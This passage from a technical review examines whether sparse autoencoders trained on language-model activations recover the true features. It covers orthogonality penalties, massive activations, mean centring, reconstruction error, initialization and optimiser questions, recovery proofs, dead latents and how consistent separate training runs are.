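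The OrtSAE penalty also takes little compute. At each step, it randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192, finds each latent's largest cosine with another member of its group, and adds the average of the squares of these cosines to the loss. A version that does this only every fifth step lengthened training by 4% to 11%, depending on group size. Because the penalty uses the largest signed cosine, it does little to discourage pairs of latents that point in opposite directions.

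*C²R* (2026) argues that penalizing similar decoder directions equally for all latents, including those that rarely activate, can destroy rare features early in training. Its own penalty also targets latents with similar decoder directions, but it scales with how strongly they activate. Combining the two penalties can improve results further.

Muchane and colleagues use a different kind of penalty to discourage the general latents in their hierarchical SAE from representing the same concept. It pushes one latent's encoder weights to be perpendicular to another's decoder direction, so two decoder directions can still overlap if the encoder can separate them.

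These methods change only the SAE, but Miller and colleagues also changed the language model. They took a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and fine-tuned it on mathematical problems, penalizing the squared inner products between decoder directions. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the model around it with a low-rank method that adjusts relatively few weights. All information had to pass through the SAE, which allowed only 20 active latents per token.

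Across the three penalty strengths tested, stronger penalties produced less overlap. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly from that of a model trained the same way without the penalty, and if anything was slightly higher. This comparison measures how making the directions more perpendicular affects accuracy, but not the effect of forcing everything through 20 latents, because both models had that constraint. It also covers only mathematics.

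The fine-tuned model allowed fairly precise edits. In a problem about someone called Mike, the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer of 624.

Barez and colleagues see this approach as a way to make features identifiable, and write that it gives activations a unique representation. The classical condition doesn't support that conclusion here. With 20 active latents, it requires M to be below 0.026, but 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have an M of about 0.13. A penalty on the sum of squared inner products mainly reduces the average overlap, so a few close pairs could remain.

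Some interference is also unavoidable with this many latents. If we read each latent by taking the inner product with its direction, raising one latent by 1 changes the readings of all the others. By the Welch bound, the squares of these changes add up to at least 27 on average, although a typical change is only about 0.02. The model can avoid most of this interference only by ignoring small readings, as a TopK encoder does.

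## Are coefficients bounded and centred, and is the remainder noise?

Coefficients in language models are neither tightly bounded nor centred, but researchers can fix much of both problems before training an SAE by removing a few extremely large values and subtracting the average activation. The part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained is harder to deal with because its size depends strongly on the activation, whereas independent noise would be about equally large on every token.

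### How strongly do features activate?

The clustering theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra requires every nonzero coefficient to have magnitude between 1 and a constant C. They prove it for C = 1 and note that a larger C weakens the result only by constant factors, but those factors can be large. Each interfering term in the inner product of two samples can grow by a factor of C², while a shared feature may still contribute only 1, so the largest number of active features k that the test can handle falls by a factor of C². With d = 4,096, √d is 64, so C = 8 would reduce the limit to one active feature even without the logarithmic factor.

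A single SAE latent can activate at a wide range of strengths. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Of the tokens that activated the latent, 81% were Arabic, but this share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% above a strength of 5. This implies that at least a fifth of the latent's activations were below 5, so there is no clear gap between "off" and "on".

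The true feature might still have such a gap. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find, in which case unrelated features would activate it weakly. The SAE's design can create a gap by itself, because a JumpReLU latent can't take nonzero values below its threshold, so a gap there isn't evidence about the activations. Gao and colleagues noticed that the distribution of a latent's strengths often has several peaks, especially in early layers, but they describe this as anecdotal.

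Weak activations mostly make the clustering algorithm need more data. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 and interference is negligible, two samples that share one feature pass the threshold of 1/2 only 15% of the time, and they never pass if the feature's strength is below 0.5 in either sample. The algorithm would build each cluster from samples where the feature is strong, which can be enough to estimate the atom.

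### Massive activations

The upper bound fails by a much wider margin. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a coordinate of size 2,622 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest was 7,100 and the median 0.3. Researchers call these single-coordinate values massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

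*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares 27 models from eight families. The largest activations range from the hundreds in some models to about 700,000 in a version of Gemma 3 27B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B, but this may depend on which tokens the researchers measured. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance when they included the first token position and 3% when they excluded it.

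A single massive activation would make the inner-product test fail. The two large coordinates in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, so they form a vector of length about 3,000. An ordinary activation in that layer has length about 20, judging by the median coordinate. If the massive direction has an inner product of 0.01 with an ordinary atom whose coefficient is 1, this pair alone adds 30 to the inner product being tested, which is sixty times the threshold of 0.5.

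Massive activations are too large for any useful bound C, but they hardly vary, so they are easy to separate from the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate had a standard deviation of only 141 across 100 texts. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced each one with its mean, accuracy stayed the same, so the model depends on these values only as constants.

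Later studies traced the constants to specific layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they arise in a single layer, after which the affected token's activation points in nearly the same direction for every input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks add the large values and a few late blocks cancel them. Changing the model's internal normalization suppressed these values without worsening its predictions, so future models may not have them.

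In dictionary-learning terms, this looks like one atom with a huge, nearly constant coefficient on a few tokens. The simplest fix is to exclude those tokens. Dropping the first position is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance afterwards. Removing the direction itself, as Delisle and Tan did, works for both models.

Leaving the dominant direction in the activations also makes an SAE's overall fit look better than its fit to everything else. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance is only about (1 − w) times the unexplained share of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

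Another remedy is to scale every activation to the same length, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-2. This limits the size of the coefficients without changing the atoms or supports. But the main clustering theorem requires the coefficients to be independent given the support, and scaling removes that independence by dividing all the coefficients in an activation by a common factor.

### The common mean

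The same theorem requires each coefficient to average zero when its feature is active. SAE latents can't meet this condition because they are never negative. Some true features probably take both signs, as the pairs of opposite dense latents suggest, but a feature for Arabic script presumably takes only one.

Positive coefficients do the most damage when the atoms lean in a common direction. If y and y′ are two independent activations and ȳ is the average activation, then

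average of ⟨y, y′⟩ = ‖ȳ‖²

This happened in the earlier example when all coefficients were +1 and all overlaps were +0.01, so samples with no common feature looked linked. Such overlaps arise if every atom has a component of 0.1 along one common direction. If we first subtract ȳ from every sample, unrelated pairs drop to about 0 and pairs that share one feature drop to about 1, so the test works again.

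Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the size of the mean at 454 combinations of model and layer. They used

γ = ‖ȳ‖ / ‖s‖

where s holds the standard deviation of each coordinate, after normalizing each activation. Two unrelated activations then have an average cosine similarity of γ²/(1 + γ²). This is below 0.5 for GPT-2, where γ is less than 1, and about 0.98 for a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, where γ is about 8. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes the same problem for clustering by cosine similarity, where a large mean puts all the cluster centres in one narrow cone.

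An SAE can learn the mean through its offsets, but it may do so slowly. Before it has, the input to latent i is

⟨wᵢ, ȳ⟩ + ⟨wᵢ, y − ȳ⟩

where wᵢ is the latent's encoder weights. The first term is the same for every token, and if it is large enough, the latent is either always active or never active. On synthetic data with a γ of 5 or less, the offset reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps. With a γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% after 2 million.

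Subtracting the mean before training solves this. On synthetic data with a γ of 40, it raised the average cosine similarity between true atoms and their closest decoder directions from 0.38 to 0.97. It made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested. So the mean seems to be a smaller obstacle in language models than in protein models.

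Subtracting the mean can shift ordinary activations away from zero if massive activations are still in the data. Suppose one token in 128 has a coefficient of 3,000 along some direction and all other tokens have zero. The mean along that direction is about 23, so subtracting it gives every ordinary activation a component of about −23. That is larger in magnitude than the full length of an ordinary activation in LLaMA2-7B. Simon and colleagues by default subtract the geometric median instead. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and a few outliers barely move it.

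Centring also doesn't even out the variance across directions. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions accounted for 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents were dead after training even with centred data. Centring left some latents dead at the start of training, and whitening removed these.

Even without outliers, centred data don't satisfy the theorem's assumption. If a feature has frequency p and a coefficient of 1 when active, subtracting the mean changes its coefficient to 1 − p when active and −p otherwise, so active coefficients still average almost 1 rather than 0. The test works in the example only because the supports are random and the interference therefore cancels on average. Random signs would make it cancel for any two supports.

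Text doesn't have random supports. Two passages about biology may share no feature and still differ from the overall mean in the same way. On average, their inner product then equals the squared distance between the mean of biology text and the mean of all text, so the test may link them. A proof for centred positive coefficients would therefore need a further condition on which features occur together. Arora, Ge and Moitra's weaker theorem doesn't require centring, but it only holds for k up to about d^(1/4), which is 7 for Gemma 2 2B. The centring requirement seems to come from the method of proof, since Peng and colleagues' recovery principle doesn't need it.

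### What is in the reconstruction error?

The clustering theorem allows only noise that is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction, and independent of the features. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to σ²/ε², where σ is the noise's standard deviation and ε is the permitted error in each atom.

We can observe an SAE's error, but not the noise in a language model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) divides the error into three parts: features for which the SAE has no latent, a dense part of the activation that no sparse combination can represent, and mistakes the SAE introduces. Only the dense part corresponds to noise in the theorems.

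*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. It left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations at the first position can't explain the results. It then fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error and tested the map on held-out activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, with lower values for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0.

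This result alone doesn't rule out independent noise. The noise is part of the activation, so a linear map can recover some of it, or all of it in a direction where nothing else varies. When Engels and colleagues added Gaussian noise to synthetic activations, most of the noise appeared in the linearly predictable part of the error.

The size of the error is better evidence that the remainder is not noise. At most layers, a linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Independent Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions would have nearly the same squared length on every token, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the mean, and no linear formula could predict the small differences.

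Missing features would explain why the error's size is predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular atoms aᵢ, each with a fixed coefficient sᵢ when active. Let v be the sum of sᵢaᵢ over all missing features. The inner product of the error with v is the sum of sᵢ² over the active ones, which is the error's squared length. Missing features don't violate the theorem, because they belong in the dictionary. They only mean that the SAE is too small or has failed to learn them.

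### Does the error disappear in wider SAEs?

If missing features were the whole explanation, a wide enough SAE would remove the error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 held near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with

0.186 + 2.708 × h^(−0.317)

where h is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction lowered the unexplained share to about 12%, and this figure was nearly the same at every width. The error of a small SAE on a token also predicted that of a larger one well, so both struggled with the same tokens.

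Engels and colleagues think the SAE itself introduces most of the remaining 12%, which they call nonlinear error. This error looks less like a sum of missing features than the linear part does. Its size was harder to predict, and a new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. The new SAE's latents were also slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still worsened the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

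Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and searched for better coefficients for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of that part. The cause could be errors in the decoder directions, or features that trace curves rather than straight lines.

The constant 12% may also reflect the choice of L0. The nonlinear error fell as L0 rose, and an L0 of 60 is well below the 200 or more active features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for a middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. At some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. The method of separating the two parts worked on synthetic activations built from SAE latents, but not on those built from random directions, where even noise-free data gave misleading results.

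Delisle and Tan found a similar remainder in smaller SAEs for a wider range of models. With 64 active latents, their SAEs failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training cut this error by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Massive activations therefore account for little of the error in most models.

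The remainder's effect on recovery depends on whether it changes with the active features. Independent noise averages out when the clustering algorithm combines samples that contain a feature with the same sign. But if the remainder averages b over those samples, the estimate tends towards aᵢ + b when the coefficient is 1. If b has length 0.3 and is perpendicular to the atom, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true atom levels off at 0.96, however much data we use.

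A theorem could allow for this by guaranteeing recovery of each atom only up to an error of about the length of b. If the dense part lies in a few fixed directions, researchers could also remove it before training, as with massive activations. Neither approach would help much if b is large and differs from feature to feature. The experiments by Engels and colleagues don't measure b.

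## Do the proofs cover a sparse autoencoder trained from a random start with Adam?

None of the recovery guarantees covers an SAE trained from a random start with Adam. Theorems about gradient updates usually assume that the starting dictionary is already close to the true one. Chen and colleagues prove recovery from random weights, but only for a simplified algorithm that needs far more latents than anyone could train. Ordinary training often finds most of the atoms in synthetic data, so the lack of a proof is not evidence that SAEs fail.

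### How close is a random start?

Arora and colleagues require each starting atom to be within a distance of order 1/log d of a true atom. For d = 4,096, with natural logarithms and a constant of 1, this distance is 0.12, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.993. The best of 131,072 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with a given atom. Reaching 0.993 by chance would take more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ random directions.

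The proof requires a starting dictionary close to the true one because the algorithm uses its current dictionary to estimate the coefficients. It takes the inner product of the activation with each atom and sets the result to zero if it is less than half the smallest possible coefficient. Suppose seven features are active with coefficients of +1 or −1, which is about the most the theorem allows for this d. With a good dictionary, active features give values near ±1 and inactive ones typically give about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. With a random dictionary, a feature contributes only about 0.07 to the inner product, even for the best-aligned atom. No inner product reaches the threshold, so every estimated coefficient is zero and the dictionary never changes.

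A TopK SAE avoids this standstill because it always keeps some latents active. But at the start, it selects the latents nearest to the whole activation, so the first updates move them towards a mixture of all seven atoms.

### Finding a close start

Arora and colleagues provide a separate algorithm for the starting dictionary. It picks two samples u and v, and computes

M = average of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ

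over many other samples y. Suppose u and v have only feature i in common. If y also contains feature i, both inner products are large, and y gets a large weight. The coefficient of y on feature i enters the weight twice, so its sign cancels and all these samples push M in the same direction. A sample that shares one feature with u and a different one with v can also get a large weight, but any such combination is much rarer if features are nearly independent. The weighted samples therefore vary most along aᵢ.

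The algorithm accepts the main direction of M as a starting atom if the largest singular value is big enough and the second is much smaller, which indicates that u and v share exactly one feature. It skips directions it has already found and continues until it has m atoms. The number of samples it needs is proportional to mk, up to logarithmic factors, and mk is about a million for m = 131,072 and k = 7.

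This closes the gap in theory, but only if the activations meet the theorem's other assumptions.

### What practitioners do instead

According to Arora and colleagues, dictionary learning usually starts from random directions or randomly chosen samples. They write that these starts often work, but that they don't know how to analyse them, and they leave the success of random starts as an open question.

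Starting from samples helps most when k is small. If an activation is the sum of k nearly perpendicular atoms with equal coefficients, its cosine with each atom is 1/√k. For k = 7 this is 0.38, which is much better than a random direction but far from 0.993. For k = 200 it is 0.07, no better than the best of 131,072 random directions.

Gao and colleagues give each latent a random decoder direction and start its encoder weights in the same direction. Training can then change the encoder and decoder separately. This initialization makes each latent respond to the direction it adds to the reconstruction, but it doesn't bring that direction any closer to a true atom.

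They also add an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents (those inactive for 10 million tokens) to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. It typically uses the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder outputs. This gives those latents a gradient and increases computation by about 10%.

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, instead resets dead latents towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. This can be a better start than a raw sample. If the SAE already reconstructs 190 of 200 active features perfectly, the remaining error contains only the other ten, and its cosine with each is about 0.32.

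### Decoding in the proofs and in an SAE

Arora and colleagues decode with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, similar to a JumpReLU encoder. Ruetz and Schnass's algorithms select the k largest inner products, as TopK does, but then solve a least-squares problem for the coefficients.

An SAE's encoder has its own weights and offsets, and training adjusts these and the decoder to reduce the same loss. The proofs instead cover algorithms that compute the coefficients from the current dictionary and hold them fixed while updating it. The separate encoder helps an SAE handle overlapping atoms, but it also allows errors such as absorption.

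The proofs also need the decoding to be almost perfect. Arora and colleagues show that, with random supports and a good dictionary, thresholding finds the right features when the number of active features is at most of order d/log d, where d is the activation dimension. For Gemma 2 2B, this limit is about 300 if the constant is 1. The true constant must be smaller, because with only 200 active features and coefficients of ±1, interference would push about 9% of the inactive features past a threshold of 0.5, or nearly 3,000 in a dictionary of 32,768.

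Training may not need such accuracy. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the plain TopK SAE found nearly all the atoms even though the interference was stronger relative to the coefficients, at about 0.45 for coefficients of size 1.

### What about Adam?

None of the recovery theorems covers training with Adam, the optimiser Gao and colleagues use. Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

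The 2015 proof shows why Adam would need its own argument. If a is the current estimate of an atom, a* the true atom and g the update direction, the proof requires

⟨g, a − a*⟩ ≥ α‖a − a*‖² + β‖g‖² − ε

for positive constants α and β and a small error ε. Subtracting a small multiple of g then brings a closer to a*. Adam rescales each coordinate of g, which can break this condition. Suppose a − a* = (1, −3) and g = (4, 1). Their inner product is 1, so a small gradient step reduces the error. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradient, so it replaces g with (1, 1). The inner product is then −2, and the step increases the error.

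Near the true dictionary, the update in the 2015 analysis is almost proportional to a − a*, so their entries mostly agree in sign. A similar proof for Adam may therefore be possible, but it would still have to assume a start close to the true dictionary. In practice, Adam probably helps with rare features. Plain gradient descent moves a latent in proportion to how often it is active, so rare latents move less, and Adam's rescaling removes much of that difference.

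### A proof that starts from random weights

Chen and colleagues believe they are the first to prove that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features. They assume that the activations are exact sums of a constant number of features with nonnegative coefficients, and that the atoms have independent Gaussian entries. They also assume that features have similar frequencies and rarely occur together.

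The SAE in the theorem uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and every latent has the same fixed negative offset. The SAE's output is scaled down almost to zero, so the latents don't affect each other's training. Each step moves a latent's weights towards a weighted sum of the activations it fires on, then rescales them to unit length. After a constant number of steps, every true feature has a cosine similarity close to 1 with at least one latent.

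Suppose, for example, that d = 4,096, m = 100,000 and k = 3, with equal coefficients. The theorem requires an offset so negative that a typical latent responds to only about 4 samples in 100,000. If one latent starts with a cosine of 0.11 with atom i, a sample containing feature i activates it about half the time. Samples containing feature i make up 0.003% of the data but about a quarter of the samples that activate this latent. The rest contain many different features, so the sum of all the activating samples points much more strongly along aᵢ than the latent did. At the next step, the latent therefore selects samples with feature i more reliably.

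A starting cosine of 0.11 is a far weaker requirement than 0.993, but the theorem relies on chance to achieve it for every feature. With equal coefficients, the number of latents must be at least about

m × (1/p)^k

where p is the share of samples that activate a typical latent, and p must be below 1/√m. In the example this comes to about m³, or 10¹⁵ latents. With ten active features it is at least 10³⁰. The requirement is much milder for features that sometimes have a large coefficient compared with the others in the same activation.

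The theorem leaves out interactions between latents. In simulations that included them, about three latents per feature were enough. Once one latent has learned a feature, the SAE subtracts that feature from the error, so training no longer moves the other latents toward it.

Chen and colleagues ran a version on Qwen2.5-1.5B that differs from the theorem in almost every respect. It used the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

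| | Theorem | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | exact sums of a constant number of features, with similar frequencies | MLP outputs at layers 2, 13 and 26, on code and Wikipedia text |
| Atoms | independent Gaussian entries | unknown |
| Number of latents | about m³ when k = 3 | 66,000 |
| Interaction between latents | none | all contribute to one reconstruction |
| Offsets | one fixed value | adjusted during training, in ten groups |
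| Activation function | smooth version of ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Other trained parameters | none besides the weights | output scales and a centring vector |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with unit-length weights, on all the data at once | AdamW (Adam with weight decay), on small batches |

Each of the ten groups has a target frequency, from 10% for the first group down to 0.1% for the last. Every 50 steps, training lowers the offset of any latent that is active more often than its target and raises the offset of any that has almost stopped activating. Several groups are necessary because, in the theory, a latent learns a feature only if the latent's frequency is somewhat above the feature's. In simulations with two kinds of features, a single group missed many of the rarer features when they were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. The grouped version still found a good share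 of them when that ratio was below 0.1.

With the same number of active latents, the grouped version reconstructed Qwen2.5-1.5B activations about as well as TopK, which doesn't adjust offsets in this way. It reconstructed them better than a single group or an SAE with the usual penalty on the sum of the latents. The result changed little with the choice of groups, as long as there were at least ten and the highest target was high enough. These experiments don't test recovery, because the true features are unknown.

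### Would a perfect optimiser find the true dictionary?

Two papers study the minima of the loss rather than how training proceeds. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with tied weights and no offsets, assuming that each feature switches on independently with probability 1 − S. They prove that if S approaches 1, and no two atoms have a positive inner product, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error and the latents equal the true coefficients. If the SAE also has exactly m latents, this solution is unique up to order.

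Both conditions are very restrictive. The average number of active features is k = m(1 − S), so the limit describes data in which almost no activation has more than one active feature. A d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d directions if no two have a positive inner product, which gives a maximum of 8,192 atoms for d = 4,096. The paper's synthetic test has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the maximum is 40.

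Cui and colleagues show that, without extreme sparsity, the true dictionary can still minimise the loss while the latents are wrong. In one example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Any method that favours sparse answers would make the same mistake, because (0.5, 0.2) is also the sum of the first two atoms with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2.

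In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) look for bad solutions where training could get stuck. They replace the loss with a simpler one that counts only activations with a single active feature. If we fix which features activate which latents, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. They call it piecewise biconvex because the pattern of active latents can change during training.

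This structure allows partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss without changing the pattern. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, and an SAE with two latents can use only one at a time. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and the second is dead, with all its weights at zero. The SAE reconstructs both features as (0.5, 0.5), with a total squared error of 1. The gradient is zero at this solution, even though two correct latents would reduce the error to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima exist for every achievable division of the features among latents in which at least one latent responds to several features.

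A partial minimum doesn't necessarily trap gradient descent, which changes both sets of weights at once. If the SAE in the example could use both latents together, small weights along (1, −1) in the second latent's encoder and decoder would immediately reduce the error. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often training ends in a bad solution.

The simplified loss is accurate only for extremely sparse data. Tang and colleagues bound its difference from the true loss by k²C, where k is the average number of active features and C is the largest squared error on any activation. They require k to be at most 1, and even at k = 1 the bound equals that largest error.

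Tang and colleagues' own benchmark goes beyond this range, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and an average of ten active. An ordinary TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the features at a cosine threshold of 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosine was 0.21 to 0.24, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. Tang and colleagues compared the features with encoder weights rather than decoder directions, which may make some SAEs look worse than they are. Fixing some latents near known features raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 88%. So bad minima may make a TopK SAE miss some features, but it can still find most of them.

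### Do dead latents show that training fails?

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs were dead without a tied start and AuxK. With both, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. They also cite Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents could mean that training failed to find features that exist, or that the SAE has more latents than the activations have features.

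In some models, the cause is clearly the starting point. Simon and colleagues calculate how many latents begin training with a constant negative input, caused by a large average activation, that no token can overcome. The expected share is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the mean-to-spread ratio from the previous section, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. For γ = 1 this is about 0.001%, and for very large γ it approaches 50%. A TopK SAE loses many more, because latents with a large positive constant input win every time. With 64 of 8,192 latents active and γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the corresponding formula predicts 98%.

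For AlphaFold3, the measured share of dead latents at the start was also 98%, and subtracting the mean reduced it to under 5%. Because these latents were dead before training began, they aren't evidence that the model had no more features to find. In ESM3, another protein model, an SAE trained on centred data recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with four times as many latents.

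The optimisation seems to be why 90% of the latents were dead in GPT-2 small. The mean doesn't explain it, because γ is below 1 there and Gao and colleagues had already set the SAE's centring vector to the geometric median. The latents weren't too rare to count as alive either, since the SAE had about 2 million latents and an L0 of 32, so a latent of average frequency should activate about 150 times in 10 million tokens. A tied start and AuxK together removed most of the dead latents without changing the activations or the size of the SAE. Gao and colleagues also noticed, anecdotally, that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced the number of dead latents.

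*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, sparse autoencoders have more dead latents when the activations they are trained on vary in fewer directions, as attention outputs especially do. It proposes starting the latents inside the subspace where the activations vary, which would help if random latents point mostly in directions where the activations barely vary. But activations that vary in fewer directions might also contain fewer features, so some of the latents could be surplus.

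Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling dead latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss. They interpret this as an escape from partial minima, but the lower loss isn't conclusive, because extra live latents can reduce the error even if they only split features that the SAE has already found. Gao and colleagues note that with infinitely many latents, their TopK SAE would already be optimal at its random start.

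The number of live latents is a poor estimate of m. It can be too low if training leaves features without a latent, and too high if several latents share one feature. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead under the 10-million-token rule, even if its direction were exactly right.

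## Do separate training runs find the same dictionary?

Separate training runs find only partly the same dictionary. Two runs share from about 30% to more than 90% of their latents, depending on the model, the SAE and how researchers count shared latents. If the theorems' assumptions held and training succeeded, two SAEs with the right number of latents would agree completely, apart from the order of the latents. Low agreement therefore means at least one of these conditions fails, but it doesn't show which. Runs can also agree closely without having succeeded, because they can all learn the same wrong dictionary.

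### Measuring agreement

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers must first match the latents in one SAE to those in the other. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in the first SAE with a different latent in the second so as to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Paulo and Belrose apply it once to the decoder directions and once to the encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

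A simpler rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents share that neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules matched almost exactly the same latents.

Other studies report the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is not comparable with the share of pairs above a threshold. If 70% of latents match perfectly and the other 30% have a cosine of 0.33 with their partners, the average is 0.80 and 70% of latents count as shared. The average is also 0.80 if every latent has a cosine of 0.80 with its partner, but then all of them count as shared.

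An average similarity also needs a baseline, because even two random dictionaries contain some similar directions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) calculates this baseline from the largest inner products between random directions. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic, with d = 128, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.73, while random dictionaries would reach about 0.30.

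A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients, so Nelson and colleagues also compared the supports. They paired the latents by their decoder directions, then divided the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the support overlap was only 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 active latents had an active partner.

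The encoder can cause much of this disagreement. On synthetic data, SAEs with AbsTopK had an average cosine of 0.94 and a support overlap of 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries but found the coefficients with a slower method that picks atoms one at a time, the overlap rose to 0.91. On Pythia-160M, the same change lowered the overlap.

### How many latents recur?

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the outputs of one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Every SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure from the first section is for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

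Adding runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable features.

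Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. They called 52% of latents stable because they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% unstable because they recurred in at most 5%.

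The stable latents carried most of the useful information. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Automated explanations of unstable latents tended to describe spelling, and 39% of them included the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

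The decoder directions of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of equally many stable latents, and the main directions of their subspace in one run fit the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as that run's own. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents from different runs often point in different directions within a shared subspace. However, this subspace only loosely constrains where they point, because its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of d, or at least 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

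They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few latents recurred across runs, although automated explanations could still score highly. The recurring latents therefore depend on structure the language model learned in training, which the explanation scores alone would not have shown.

### Why do the estimates differ?

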